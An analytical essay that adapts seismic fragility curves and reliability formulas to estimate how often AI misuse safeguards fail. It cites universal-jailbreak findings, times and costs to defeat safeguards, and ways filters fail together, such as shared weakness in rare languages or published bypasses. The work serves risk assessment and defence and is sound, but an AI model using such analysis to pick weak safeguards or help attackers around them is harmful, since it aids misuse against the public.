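The fitted curve for refusals works the same way, with the attacker's log-odds as the load and the target's log-odds plus 0.46 as the median strength. Differences in attackers' ability widen the curve, as do differences in their setups. When the average attacker's log-odds are one unit below the target's, about 7% of attackers succeed if they all have the same ability, and about 15% succeed if their log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1.

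Information security has a similar model called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). It defines vulnerability as the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the resistance of the defence. Analysts rate both on a percentile scale, so a defence at the 90th percentile should stop 90% of attackers.

Percentiles of attacker skill are easy to explain, but they go out of date when AI makes all attackers more capable. Suppose skill follows a normal distribution and new tools raise everyone by one standard deviation. An unchanged defence that used to stop 90% of attackers would now stop 61%. A fixed scale such as a benchmark score separates the change in attackers from any change in the defence.

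This suggests replacing the single capability axis, at least for refusals. An analyst needs the capability of the guarded model, the capability of the attacker and a term for the strength of the safeguards:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(x_a - x_t) + b$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_t$ are the two capabilities in log-odds, $k$ is the slope and $b$ shifts the curve sideways. In the median line $b$ is −0.79, but better safety training or an added classifier would lower it. If a developer lowered $b$ to −3.79, an equally capable attacker would succeed 2% of the time instead of 31%. Getting the same improvement from capability alone would require raising a model's score from 62% to 90%.

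### Does safety work explain more than capability?

Other evidence suggests that the guarded model's capability matters much less than Panfilov and colleagues' results imply. The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The institute found that the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained under 10% of the variance in their robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

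More capable models in the competition tended to be slightly more robust, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on the competition, calls the correlation minimal and inconsistent. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on benchmarks, but it was not comparably more robust. If capability is that weak a predictor, knowing a model's capability would reduce the spread of a fragility curve by only about 5%.

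Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, found a corresponding $R^2$ of 0.83. Part of the difference comes from their wide range of models, from very small to leading ones, which makes any trend easier to see. But if the slope and scatter were the same in both studies, range alone would explain the competition's lower $R^2$ only if its models spanned about a seventh of the capability range in Panfilov and colleagues' study, which seems too narrow. They also left out the four outliers and gave all targets the same safety instructions, which removed some of the differences between developers. The competition used human attackers and tested agents, where models may fail in different ways.

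The time needed to get past a model's safeguards is another measure of their robustness. The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. As of late 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. They needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

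That is a ratio of about 40, from one measurement of each system. If the logarithm of the time needed had a standard deviation of 1, a difference this large would be 2.6 standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute doesn't say whether they came from the same developer. The second system may also have been more capable, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of capability from that of safety work.

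*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the roughly 30-fold difference. The institute attributes the difference mainly to extra protection for biology, such as dedicated monitors. Biological misuse may also be easier to recognise because fewer harmless requests resemble it.

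Differences between developers are just as large. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four flagship models with attacks built from mostly public methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 guided by experts. The attacks were meant to get help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

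| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The lower bound for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It applies only to this kind of search. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so they don't show that either model would withstand a determined expert.

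All four were their developers' leading models, and capability seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Timm and colleagues say the developers with weaker safeguards could fix them with publicly described methods that others already use. Their comparison of two models from the same developer also shows no general improvement from one release to the next. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.

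The evidence favours safety work over capability as the explanation for differences in robustness, but nobody outside the companies can measure safety work directly. Panfilov and colleagues would have liked to use the computing power spent on safety training, but developers rarely publish it. Without that figure, analysts may infer the effort from the robustness they want to explain. The UK AI Security Institute is in a better position because it works with several developers on their safeguards. Everyone else has to estimate $b$ separately for each model and each type of request, and can infer little from those estimates about the next release.

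### Attackers look for the weakest point

An earthquake loads all the components of a plant, whereas an attacker can choose which safeguard to test, on which model, and how. In FAR.AI's results, 6.3% of randomly assembled attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77% and 46% of expert-guided attacks. If the real attackers were experts, a failure rate averaged over random attacks would be too low by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

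The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more general objection in 2008, when US agencies were estimating the risk of terrorism as threat times vulnerability times consequence. He argued that analysts shouldn't assign fixed probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, who adapt to what they learn about the defences. The three factors are also correlated, since attackers prefer targets that are vulnerable and valuable, and multiplying separate estimates ignores this. He recommended instead modelling how the defender allocates its resources and how the attacker then chooses the best remaining option.

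An example with two AI models that are equally useful for causing some harm illustrates his objection. Suppose attackers get past model A's safeguards in 50% of campaigns and model B's in 10%, and 80% of attackers use A while the rest use B. Overall, 42% of campaigns succeed. A's developer then cuts the failure rate of its safeguards to 5%. An analyst who assumes the same share of attackers will use each model would predict an overall success rate of 6%. If all the attackers move to B, the rate is 10%. If they try both models in turn, and the failures are independent, it is 14.5%.

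An attacker can switch to another model only if that model is capable enough for the task. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore delay a harm until developers of less capable models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period, in which defenders can prepare, an adaptation buffer. Capability thus affects which model an attacker chooses, even if it has little effect on whether the safeguards hold.

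One reply to Cox is that a fragility curve needn't predict what attackers will do. It can give the probability of failure on the condition that a certain kind of attacker spends a certain effort on a certain version of the safeguard. Seismic curves are conditional in the same sense. With effort measured in hours of expert time, the curve for version $v$ could be

$$F(e \mid v) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(e/e_v)}{\beta}\right)$$

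where $e$ is the time spent and $e_v$ is the time at which an expert has an even chance of success.

Suppose the institute's 10 minutes and seven hours are the medians for its two systems, and the spread is 1. An expert with one hour would defeat the earlier system 96% of the time and the later one, with its improved safeguards, 3% of the time. An expert with 40 hours, about a working week, would defeat the later system 96% of the time.

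Testers can try to cover the high end of this curve without spending all those hours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's methods, recommends giving testers advantages that real attackers wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or more lenient thresholds. Nobody knows how many hours of a real attacker's time such an advantage is worth, so the results would be hard to place on the effort axis. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that while testing can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

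How much an attacker can achieve in an hour also changes over time. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so an hour of expert time may achieve more in 2026 than in 2024, especially if the expert has better AI tools. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a beginner may need only minutes to get past the safeguards, and the curve for experts who start from nothing no longer applies.

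Conditioning on effort and version resolves Cox's objection for the curve, but not for the risk estimate, which still requires estimates of how many attackers will spend an hour and how many will spend a week. Those numbers depend on how strong the safeguard is, what other models are available and what attackers know about both. They have to come from a model of attackers' choices and be updated whenever a developer changes its safeguards.

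### Repair between attempts

Developers also respond to attacks. They run reward programmes for people who report weaknesses, watch for new bypasses and update their filters. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for equipment that fails and gets repaired, and it can be adapted to a safeguard:

$$U = \frac{T_r}{T_f + T_r}$$

$T_f$ is the average time until someone finds a new universal jailbreak, $T_r$ is the average time until the developer has repaired it, and $U$ is the share of time during which a known universal jailbreak remains unrepaired. If attackers take 60 days on average to find one and the developer takes 10 days on average to repair it, $U$ is 14%. Halving the repair time would reduce $U$ to 8%.

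$T_r$ includes the time the developer needs to notice the problem, which could be long if the attackers keep quiet. For a model with published weights, $T_r$ is infinite because the developer can't recall the copies. Once someone finds a way past the safeguards, $U$ stays at 100%. Attackers can usually remove such a model's safeguards cheaply anyway.

The formula also assumes that attempts arrive at random times. That is reasonable for an emergency pump, because an accident is no more likely while the pump is out for repair. But attackers may wait for a new bypass or start when they hear of one. If half of them did so and the other half attacked at random times, 57% of attempts would happen while a bypass was open, instead of 14%.

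Updates to safeguards can make test results obsolete within weeks. In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided for the test. Developing it took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

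FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 as well and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been weaker than what specialists could produce in six hours. In the second case, the same weakness or a similar one may still have been there. To find out, the institute's experts would have to spend another six hours or more on the repaired version.

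## How do the curves combine, and what does a shared capability level leave out?

Harm steps mostly become easier as capability rises, but safeguards may fail either more or less often. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters for the total risk. An attacker has to get past one safeguard and then complete two harm steps. Attackers use models with time horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours in 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of attempts, respectively. The median capacity is 32 hours for the safeguard, 16 hours for the easier step and 64 hours for the harder one. All three curves have a spread of 0.8.

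### Multiply first, then average

As in the seismic calculation, the analyst fixes a level, multiplies the probabilities at that level, and only then averages over the levels.

| Time horizon | Share of attempts | Safeguard fails | Easier step succeeds | Harder step succeeds | All three | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
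| 8 hours | 25% | 4.2% | 19.3% | 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| 16 hours | 30% | 19.3% | 50% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 50% | 80.7% | 19.3% | 7.8% | 1.95% |
| 64 hours | 10% | 80.7% | 95.8% | 50% | 38.7% | 3.87% |
| Average or total | 100% | 27.4% | 50% | 11.2% | | 5.9% |

With a 32-hour model, for example, the attacker succeeds at everything in 0.50 × 0.807 × 0.193 = 7.8% of attempts. A quarter of attempts use such a model, so this level adds 1.95 percentage points to the total. Across all levels, 5.9% of attempts cause harm.

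Multiplying the three averages in the bottom row gives 1.5%, which is too low because the attacker keeps the same model throughout, and a model good enough to defeat the safeguard is usually also good at the harm steps. It would be correct if the attacker switched to a randomly chosen model before each hurdle.

Another shortcut, using only the typical model, gives far too low a total. At the 16-hour level, in the middle of the distribution, the success rate is 0.4%, about a fifteenth of the correct total. Success rises so steeply with capability that the strong models add far more risk than the weak ones take away.

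An earthquake also links reactor core damage with the release of radioactive material. In *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants*, Lyons and Vasavada report that in recent US studies the estimated frequency of large early releases can be a significant percentage of the core damage frequency, which they attribute to dependencies associated with the seismic hazard.

### Most of the risk comes from the top

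The 64-hour models account for 10% of attempts but 65% of the risk, and the 32-hour models add another 33%. About 98% of the total risk therefore comes from levels above 16 hours, where METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. Even with exact knowledge of the lower half of every curve, an analyst could say almost nothing about the total.

In the IAEA's sample figures for the two electrical buses, the middle band of shaking contributed most to double failures. Stronger earthquakes did more damage but were rare enough to contribute less. In the AI example, the contributions are still growing at the last level, which suggests the analyst has cut off the distribution too early. A 128-hour model would succeed in 77% of attempts. If half of the attempts assigned to 64-hour models instead used a 128-hour model, the total would rise from 5.9% to 7.9%.

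The harder step is the hurdle most worth strengthening. Doubling its median capacity from 64 to 128 hours would reduce the total to 1.9%, compared with 3.2% for doubling the safeguard's and 4.5% for doubling the easier step's. The easier step matters least because the models that cause most of the harm complete it almost every time, and would still complete it fairly often if it became harder.

### The same average with a different slope

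Suppose the safeguard improves with the model, as a model's own refusals might. Its failure probability then falls with capability and crosses 50% at 8 hours, with the same spread as before. The failure probabilities are those from the first table in reverse order, from 80.7% at 4 hours and 50% at 8 down to 0.5% at 64. Because the distribution of attempts is symmetrical, the average failure rate is still 27.4%.

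The total risk still falls from 5.9% to 0.3%. Like an account check, the third safeguard in the next table doesn't depend on the model, and it fails 27.4% of the time at every capability level.

| How safeguard failure changes with capability | Average failure rate | Total risk | Level that contributes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 27.4% | 5.9% | 64 hours |
| Stays the same | 27.4% | 2.6% | 64 hours |
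| Falls | 27.4% | 0.3% | 32 hours |

If $X$ is the safeguard's failure probability at a given level and $Y$ is the probability of completing both steps at that level, then

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where $E$ is the average over the levels. The covariance is positive if $X$ and $Y$ tend to be high at the same levels, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The average of $Y$ is 9.3%, so the first term is 2.6% in all three cases. The covariance adds 3.4 percentage points for the rising safeguard and subtracts 2.2 for the falling one. The falling safeguard fails mostly in front of models that couldn't complete the harm steps anyway.

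Multiplying the three separate averages still gives 1.5%, which is now about five times too high. A falling curve doesn't always lead to an overestimate, because the two harm steps still rise together, and ignoring that lowers the estimate. With the flat safeguard, 1.5% is too low, and it would still be too low if the safeguard's failure rate fell only slightly with capability.

A developer that publishes only an average failure rate therefore leaves out important information, since the same 27.4% average can produce totals that differ almost twentyfold. The problem could arise if someone added the factor for unrestricted access that Murray and colleagues left out of SaferAI's cyber models. A single value would treat the safeguard as equally likely to fail at every capability level, so the factor would need a separate value for each level.

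### Why two pumps may fail together at the same shaking

Multiplying the probabilities in a row of the first table assumes conditional independence. For 32-hour models, this means that attempts that get past the safeguard are no more likely than other attempts to succeed at the harm steps. Seismic analysts make the same kind of assumption about components at a fixed peak acceleration, and they know it can be wrong.

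Even when the analyst holds peak ground acceleration fixed at 0.6 g, two identical pumps bolted to the same floor can fail together for shared reasons. If the building amplifies the shaking more than expected, both pumps get the extra load. And if one pump's anchor bolts are weaker than shown in the drawings, the other's probably are too.

The method for dealing with this dates from 1985 and bears the names of two of its developers, Reed and McCann. It divides each component's variability into a part that it shares with the other component and a part of its own. Variances add, so a total spread $\beta$ with a shared part $\beta^*$ leaves a separate part

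$$\beta' = \sqrt{\beta^2 - \beta^{*2}}$$

The analyst then fixes the shared part as well as the acceleration, multiplies the failure probabilities, and averages over the possible values of the shared part:

$$P(a) = \int \prod_i \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(a/A_i) - \beta^* x}{\beta_i'}\right)\phi(x)\,dx$$

$A_i$ is the median capacity of component $i$, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The variable $x$ stands for everything the components share. A positive value makes them all stronger, and a negative value makes them all weaker. Each component's own fragility curve stays the same, and only the chance of joint failure changes.

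*Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) illustrates the method with two identical water tanks. Each has a median capacity of 0.7 g, with a spread of 0.20 for randomness and 0.30 for lack of knowledge. The tanks share a spread of 0.15 of each kind, which leaves separate spreads of 0.13 and 0.26. The shared parts make up 35% of the total variance. At 0.7 g each tank fails half the time, and these values imply that both fail 31% of the time, compared with 25% if the failures were independent and 50% if they were completely dependent.

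A model of repeated loads needs to keep the two kinds of shared variability separate, because a shared weakness, like an unshared one, can either arise by chance each time or persist from one load to the next.

### "One fails, all fail"

Most seismic studies use a much simpler rule, in which identical equipment in the same place always fails together and all other equipment fails independently. The rule goes back to a research programme at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that ran from 1977 to 1982 and simulated how the responses of different components varied together. At the time, the risk calculation required an expensive Cray supercomputer, so few others repeated it.

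Michael Bohn of Sandia National Laboratories turned the results into rules of thumb. He assigned a response correlation of 1 to components on the same floor that are sensitive to the same frequencies of shaking, 0.75 if they were on different floors of the same building, and 0.5 if they shared a floor but were sensitive to different frequencies. In practice, analysts used only 1 or 0. Korlapati and colleagues quote industry guidance that recommends these two assumptions as a general rule, although it describes both as extreme.

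The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a review of this practice, *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) found that the rule overstates risk in some places and understates it in others. They recommended the Reed–McCann method for the few groups of components where the difference matters, and tried it on sets of three components. The table shows how many times per million years all three would fail.

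| Three components | Independent | Partly shared variability | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, side by side | 1.02 | 1.15 | 4.16 |
| Identical, on different floors | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Different, side by side | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Different, on different floors | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

(In the last row the middle value should not be below the first. Budnitz and colleagues blame the numerical integration.)

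For identical neighbours, assuming that all fail if one does gives 3.6 times the refined estimate. The refined estimate is surprisingly close to the one that assumes independence, but it relies on judgement. Budnitz and colleagues write that no rules or data exist for deciding how much of the variability is shared. Few components have experienced, in real earthquakes, the strong shaking that matters most. Laboratory tests often shake a single item, and many stop before anything breaks.

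Dependence instead lowers the risk when one failure is enough to cause the accident. In another of their examples, at least one of three components fails 7.79 times per million years if independent and 4.34 times if fully dependent. Korlapati and colleagues found that using the weakest component's curve for a whole group can therefore underestimate risk if several components are about equally strong.

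Experts at a workshop for the NRC project agreed that the assumption matters most where a component's failure probability is between about 5% and 25% or 35%, though they were unsure of the exact limits. At higher probabilities, all the components are likely to fail anyway. They thought failures at very low probabilities tend to have peculiar causes that even identical-looking components don't share.

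Physical distance can be a poor guide to dependence. A detailed study of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California concluded that identical components with the same natural frequency should usually count as fully dependent, even in different buildings, while components with different frequencies responded almost independently, even on the same floor. In a Japanese study that Budnitz and colleagues cite, accounting for dependence between component responses multiplied the estimated frequency of core damage at both reactors of a two-unit site by 2.3.

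### What could link failures in AI

Safeguards with the same weaknesses are the AI counterparts of identical pumps. A developer may build its input filter, its output filter and the guarded model from one base model. If that base model handles a rare language badly, both filters may miss harmful text in that language. Filters with different base models could still share the weakness if their developers trained them on the same examples of harmful requests. As at Diablo Canyon, what the components respond to probably matters more than where they are.

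Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of requests get past both. If half of the variance is shared, as the Reed–McCann formula defines it, 3.2% get past both. If the filters always miss the same requests, 10% get past both, the same as with one filter.

Differences in attacker skill can also make steps dependent, even when the steps have no technology in common. Suppose half of the attackers at some capability level are skilled and complete each step 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 30% of the time. About 30% of all attackers will complete five steps, nearly all of them skilled. Using the average rate of 60% for every step would give only 7.8%. The same skill may also help attackers get past the safeguard in the first place.

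A published bypass makes safeguards fail together for as long as it works. Suppose a bypass that always defeats two safeguards is available 10% of the time, and that the rest of the time each safeguard fails independently in 5% of attempts. Each safeguard then has an average failure rate of 14.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives a 2.1% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 10.2%.

These mechanisms are plausible, but their strength in real systems seems to be largely unmeasured. Where an analyst can identify one of them, it can go into the calculation in the same way as capability:

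$$P = \sum_c w(c) \sum_u q(u \mid c) \prod_i F_i(c,u)$$

Here $w(c)$ is the share of attempts at capability level $c$, and $u$ is a shared circumstance, such as the attacker's skill or whether a bypass is public. The probability of that circumstance at that level is $q(u \mid c)$, and $F_i(c,u)$ is the probability of getting past hurdle $i$ given both. The probability of $u$ has to depend on $c$ because, for example, skilled attackers may be more likely to use the best models. Including $u$ requires more estimates. With five capability levels, two skill levels and a bypass that is either public or not, each hurdle needs estimates for 20 combinations.

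### How wrong could the example be?

Even without knowing what the hurdles have in common, an analyst can put limits on the result, because the probability of getting past all three can't exceed the probability of getting past the hardest one. In the first version of the example, with the rising safeguard, the harder step has the lowest probability at every level. Under full dependence, every attacker who completes that step also gets past the other two hurdles, so the total equals the step's average, about 11%.

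The next table compares independence with full dependence and an intermediate case, in which the three curves share half of their variance.

| Time horizon | Independent | Half of the variance shared | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.004% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 32 hours | 7.8% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| 64 hours | 38.7% | 45.5% | 50% |
| All attempts | 5.9% | 9.0% | 11.2% |

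Across the whole mixture of models, residual dependence can at most roughly double the risk, because most of the risk comes from models that easily clear two of the three hurdles. Dependence matters much more for a single weaker model. The risk from a 16-hour model could be ten times as high as it would be under independence, and the risk from an 8-hour model more than a hundred times as high. A developer assessing one model before release may therefore face much greater uncertainty from dependence than an analyst adding up the risk from all models.

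The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study dealt with unknown dependence by taking the geometric mean of the results for independence and full dependence. Doing this at each capability level in the example gives a total of 7.9%. The formula is a compromise between the two extremes and does not use any information about what the components share.

The total could also be lower than 5.9%. Independence gives the lowest total only if success at one hurdle never makes success at another less likely. Someone who spends weeks getting past a safeguard might attract attention and lose the account before completing the harm steps. If the dependence were as negative as the three curves allow, the total would be 2.7%.

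The range is wider for the safeguard that improves with the model. The total rises almost eightfold, from 0.3% under independence to 2.5% under full dependence. The 0.3% estimate is low because it multiplies a small probability of safeguard failure by other probabilities, which is valid only if the few attackers who defeat the safeguard aren't also the ones most likely to complete the harm steps. A low estimate of this kind therefore needs better evidence of independence than a high one does.

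These limits take the curves themselves as given. An error in a median capacity could move the total outside them.

### Does conditioning on a benchmark capture dependence?

Murray and colleagues claim that conditioning each step of an attack on a benchmark score helps capture the dependence between steps. In the example, using a shared capability level raises the estimate from 1.5% to 5.9%, which supports the claim, but full residual dependence would raise it further, to 11.2%. On a ratio scale, conditioning on capability accounts for about two-thirds of the distance between the lowest and highest figures. That share depends on the example's invented inputs, but shared capability is a real source of dependence between steps.

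The benchmark score is only a proxy for a model's ability. Two models with the same score may differ in how well they recover from mistakes, for example, and the one that recovers better would do better at every step. A better capability measure would reduce this part of the residual dependence, but not the part that comes from skilled attackers or published bypasses.

SaferAI's models can also capture dependence in a second way, because the experts estimate the probability of each step given that the attacker has completed the previous one. These estimates could in principle include all the residual dependence, but only if the experts account for the fact that attackers who have come this far are better than average. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, three-quarters of those who complete the first step are skilled, which raises the correct estimate for the second step to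 75%, whereas an expert who thinks of a typical attacker would say 60%.

Some of the dependence is within individual steps, since one number covers all of an attacker's moves between machines. A method that works for one move often works again, as Murray and colleagues point out, so later moves are more likely to succeed. The models also treat each step as either passed or failed, so they miss some links between steps, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an attacker may get into a network but leave traces that make later detection more likely.

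Their calculation does preserve one kind of shared uncertainty. Each run of the simulation takes all its estimates from one expert. Suppose one expert gives 80% for each of three steps and another gives 40%. Keeping each expert's answers together produces an average success rate of 29% across all three steps, whereas mixing their answers at random would produce 22%. This corresponds to the shared lack of knowledge in the Reed–McCann method, since an expert who overestimates AI at one step may well do so at the others.

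When an attacker can use any of several techniques, the models assume that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. With two techniques that each work 30% of the time, this gives a 51% chance that at least one works. If instead 30% of companies can stop neither technique and the rest can stop both, the chance is only 30%. Assuming independence therefore makes this part of the estimate too high, but it may make the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps too low. The two errors partly cancel, but not reliably.

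Formal tools for modeling dependence already exist. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that Bayesian networks can represent dependence between the stages of an attack, which simpler models of cyber risk often leave out. They also warn that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for these networks. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on each other separately from how each behaves alone. The case with half of the variance shared is a simple copula model, and the choice of half was arbitrary. The NRC's experts similarly concluded that the mathematics for earthquakes was adequate but that they lacked data.

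## Can AI curves be tested as seismic curves are?

Engineers can find a component's fragility curve by calculating its capacity from the design, simulating earthquakes on a computer, shaking a specimen in a laboratory, inspecting plants after real earthquakes, or asking experts. Analysts of AI have some counterpart to each method, but the results are harder to check.

### How engineers find a curve

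Engineers can estimate a fragility curve from design calculations without observing any failures. Suppose an engineer designs a cabinet's anchors for 0.2 g. The bolts are typically 1.5 times as strong as the design rules assume, the steel survives twice the load because it can stretch before it breaks, and the original calculation overstated the cabinet's response by a factor of 1.5. The median capacity is then 0.2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.9 g. If the three factors have logarithmic spreads of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.23, the total spread is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.09 + 0.053} \approx 0.43$. Each factor involves expert judgement, and an error in one may go unnoticed until a strong earthquake.

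Simulations and laboratory tests often support each other. In *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves*, Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025) studied a pipe from a French reactor. Engineers had put a mock-up with three elbows on a shaking table and used the measurements to validate a computer model. The researchers could then use 80,000 simulated earthquakes, counting a failure whenever one elbow turned by more than 3.8 degrees.

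Detailed simulations take a lot of computing time. *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis of seismic fragility curves using kriging* (Gauchy, Feau and Garnier, 2022) replaces most of them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of simulations that haven't been run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. This makes it feasible to compute a whole family of curves.

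### Is the lognormal shape right?

Mai and colleagues used their 20,000 simulated earthquakes to check the lognormal assumption. For each level of shaking, they took the earthquakes within 25% of that level, scaled them to it, and counted how many pushed the steel frame past a drift limit. This gave them curves without assuming a shape. A second method, which smooths the data instead of counting, produced nearly the same curves.

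The researchers then fitted lognormal curves by maximum likelihood, which chooses the median and spread that make the observed failures most probable. These medians were within 10% of the reference values for all three drift limits, with either peak ground acceleration or spectral acceleration on the horizontal axis. Medians from regression were off by up to 19%. Lognormal curves generally fitted worse at higher drift limits, which represent more severe damage. A concrete bridge column under 531 recorded earthquakes gave similar results.

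The same three researchers were more critical in an earlier paper, *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (Sudret, Mai and Konakli, 2014), which concluded that lognormal curves "differ significantly" from curves without an assumed shape. The later paper attributes much of the error to the fitting method.

A curve that fits well in the middle can still give poor estimates of rare failures. For a component with a median of 0.9 g and a spread of 0.43, a lognormal curve and a closely matched logistic one both give a failure probability of 17% at 0.6 g. At 0.2 g the lognormal curve gives 0.02% and the logistic one 0.26%, eleven times as much. It would take several thousand tests at 0.2 g to tell which is right.

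### Fitting a curve to twenty tests

Laboratories can rarely afford that many tests, and some tests reveal only whether the component failed. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues describe three situations in which maximum likelihood doesn't produce a usable curve: nothing fails, everything fails, or every failure happens at a higher level than every survival. In the last case the best fit is a vertical step with a spread of zero, even if the true curve rises gradually.

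This happens easily in small samples. In *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves*, Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2023) applied maximum likelihood to samples of 20 and 30 simulations and got many estimates with zero spread. They avoided most of these errors with a Bayesian method, which uses the test results to update a prior distribution over possible medians and spreads.

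With only 20 tests, the Bayesian method's reliability depends on how the tests are chosen. In the 2025 study, earthquakes drawn at their natural frequencies were mostly too weak to break the pipe, and the method could produce a narrow range of nearly vertical curves that was clearly wrong. The researchers got much better results by choosing each new test so that its outcome would change the estimate as much as possible. The chosen shaking levels clustered on both sides of the median, and even 20 tests gave a range that followed the reference curve. With spectral acceleration on the axis, the bias fell little after about 100 tests, because the remaining bias came from assuming a lognormal shape.

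### Plants shaken beyond their design

On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck about 16 km from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, the largest nuclear plant in the world. The shaking at the foundations of all seven reactor units significantly exceeded the design level. The four reactors that were running or starting up shut down automatically. The IAEA's *Preliminary Findings and Lessons Learned from the 16 July 2007 Earthquake* (2007) reports no visible significant damage to safety equipment. Damage to other equipment included a transformer fire, failed anchors and oil leaks.

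The inspectors thought that cautious assumptions throughout the design had probably made up for an underestimate of the earthquake hazard. They had only three days to walk through the plant and warned of possible hidden damage. A second IAEA mission, in January 2008, also found no significant damage to the parts important to safety.

In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia more strongly than the plant was designed for. The NRC's *The North Anna Earthquake* (2012) reports that the earthquake did not damage any safety equipment. According to the operator, Dominion Virginia Power (2011), an analysis in the 1990s had already shown that the plant could withstand a much stronger earthquake than it was designed for. Onagawa, the Japanese nuclear plant closest to the epicentre of the March 2011 earthquake, also shut down safely. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami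 that followed knocked out the emergency power, a danger that curves for shaking don't cover.

A single component's survival of one earthquake is weak evidence of its capacity. At 0.6 g, a component with a median capacity of 0.9 g and a spread of 0.43 survives 83% of the time. With a median of 1.8 g, it survives 99.5% of the time, so survival hardly distinguishes the two medians. But if twenty components with independent capacities all survive, that result is 40 times as likely with the higher median. An undamaged plant is therefore fairly good evidence that engineers haven't greatly overestimated capacities in general. Since nothing failed, it can't show where any of the curves rise.

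### What AI analysts have instead

| Source of seismic curves | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design calculation | Estimate from a safeguard's parts, such as a filter's error rate | No established rule connects the error rate to attackers' capability |
| Simulation | Automated attacks and practice networks | Simulated attackers may behave differently from real ones |
| Shaking-table test | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguard | Developers may change the safeguard afterwards |
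| Earthquake experience | Records of real misuse | Many failures remain hidden |
| Expert judgement | Expert judgement | Experts get little feedback on their estimates |

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed models of causes, while AI companies have benchmarks. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Failures of misuse safeguards are often hidden, because people who get harmful help have no reason to report it.

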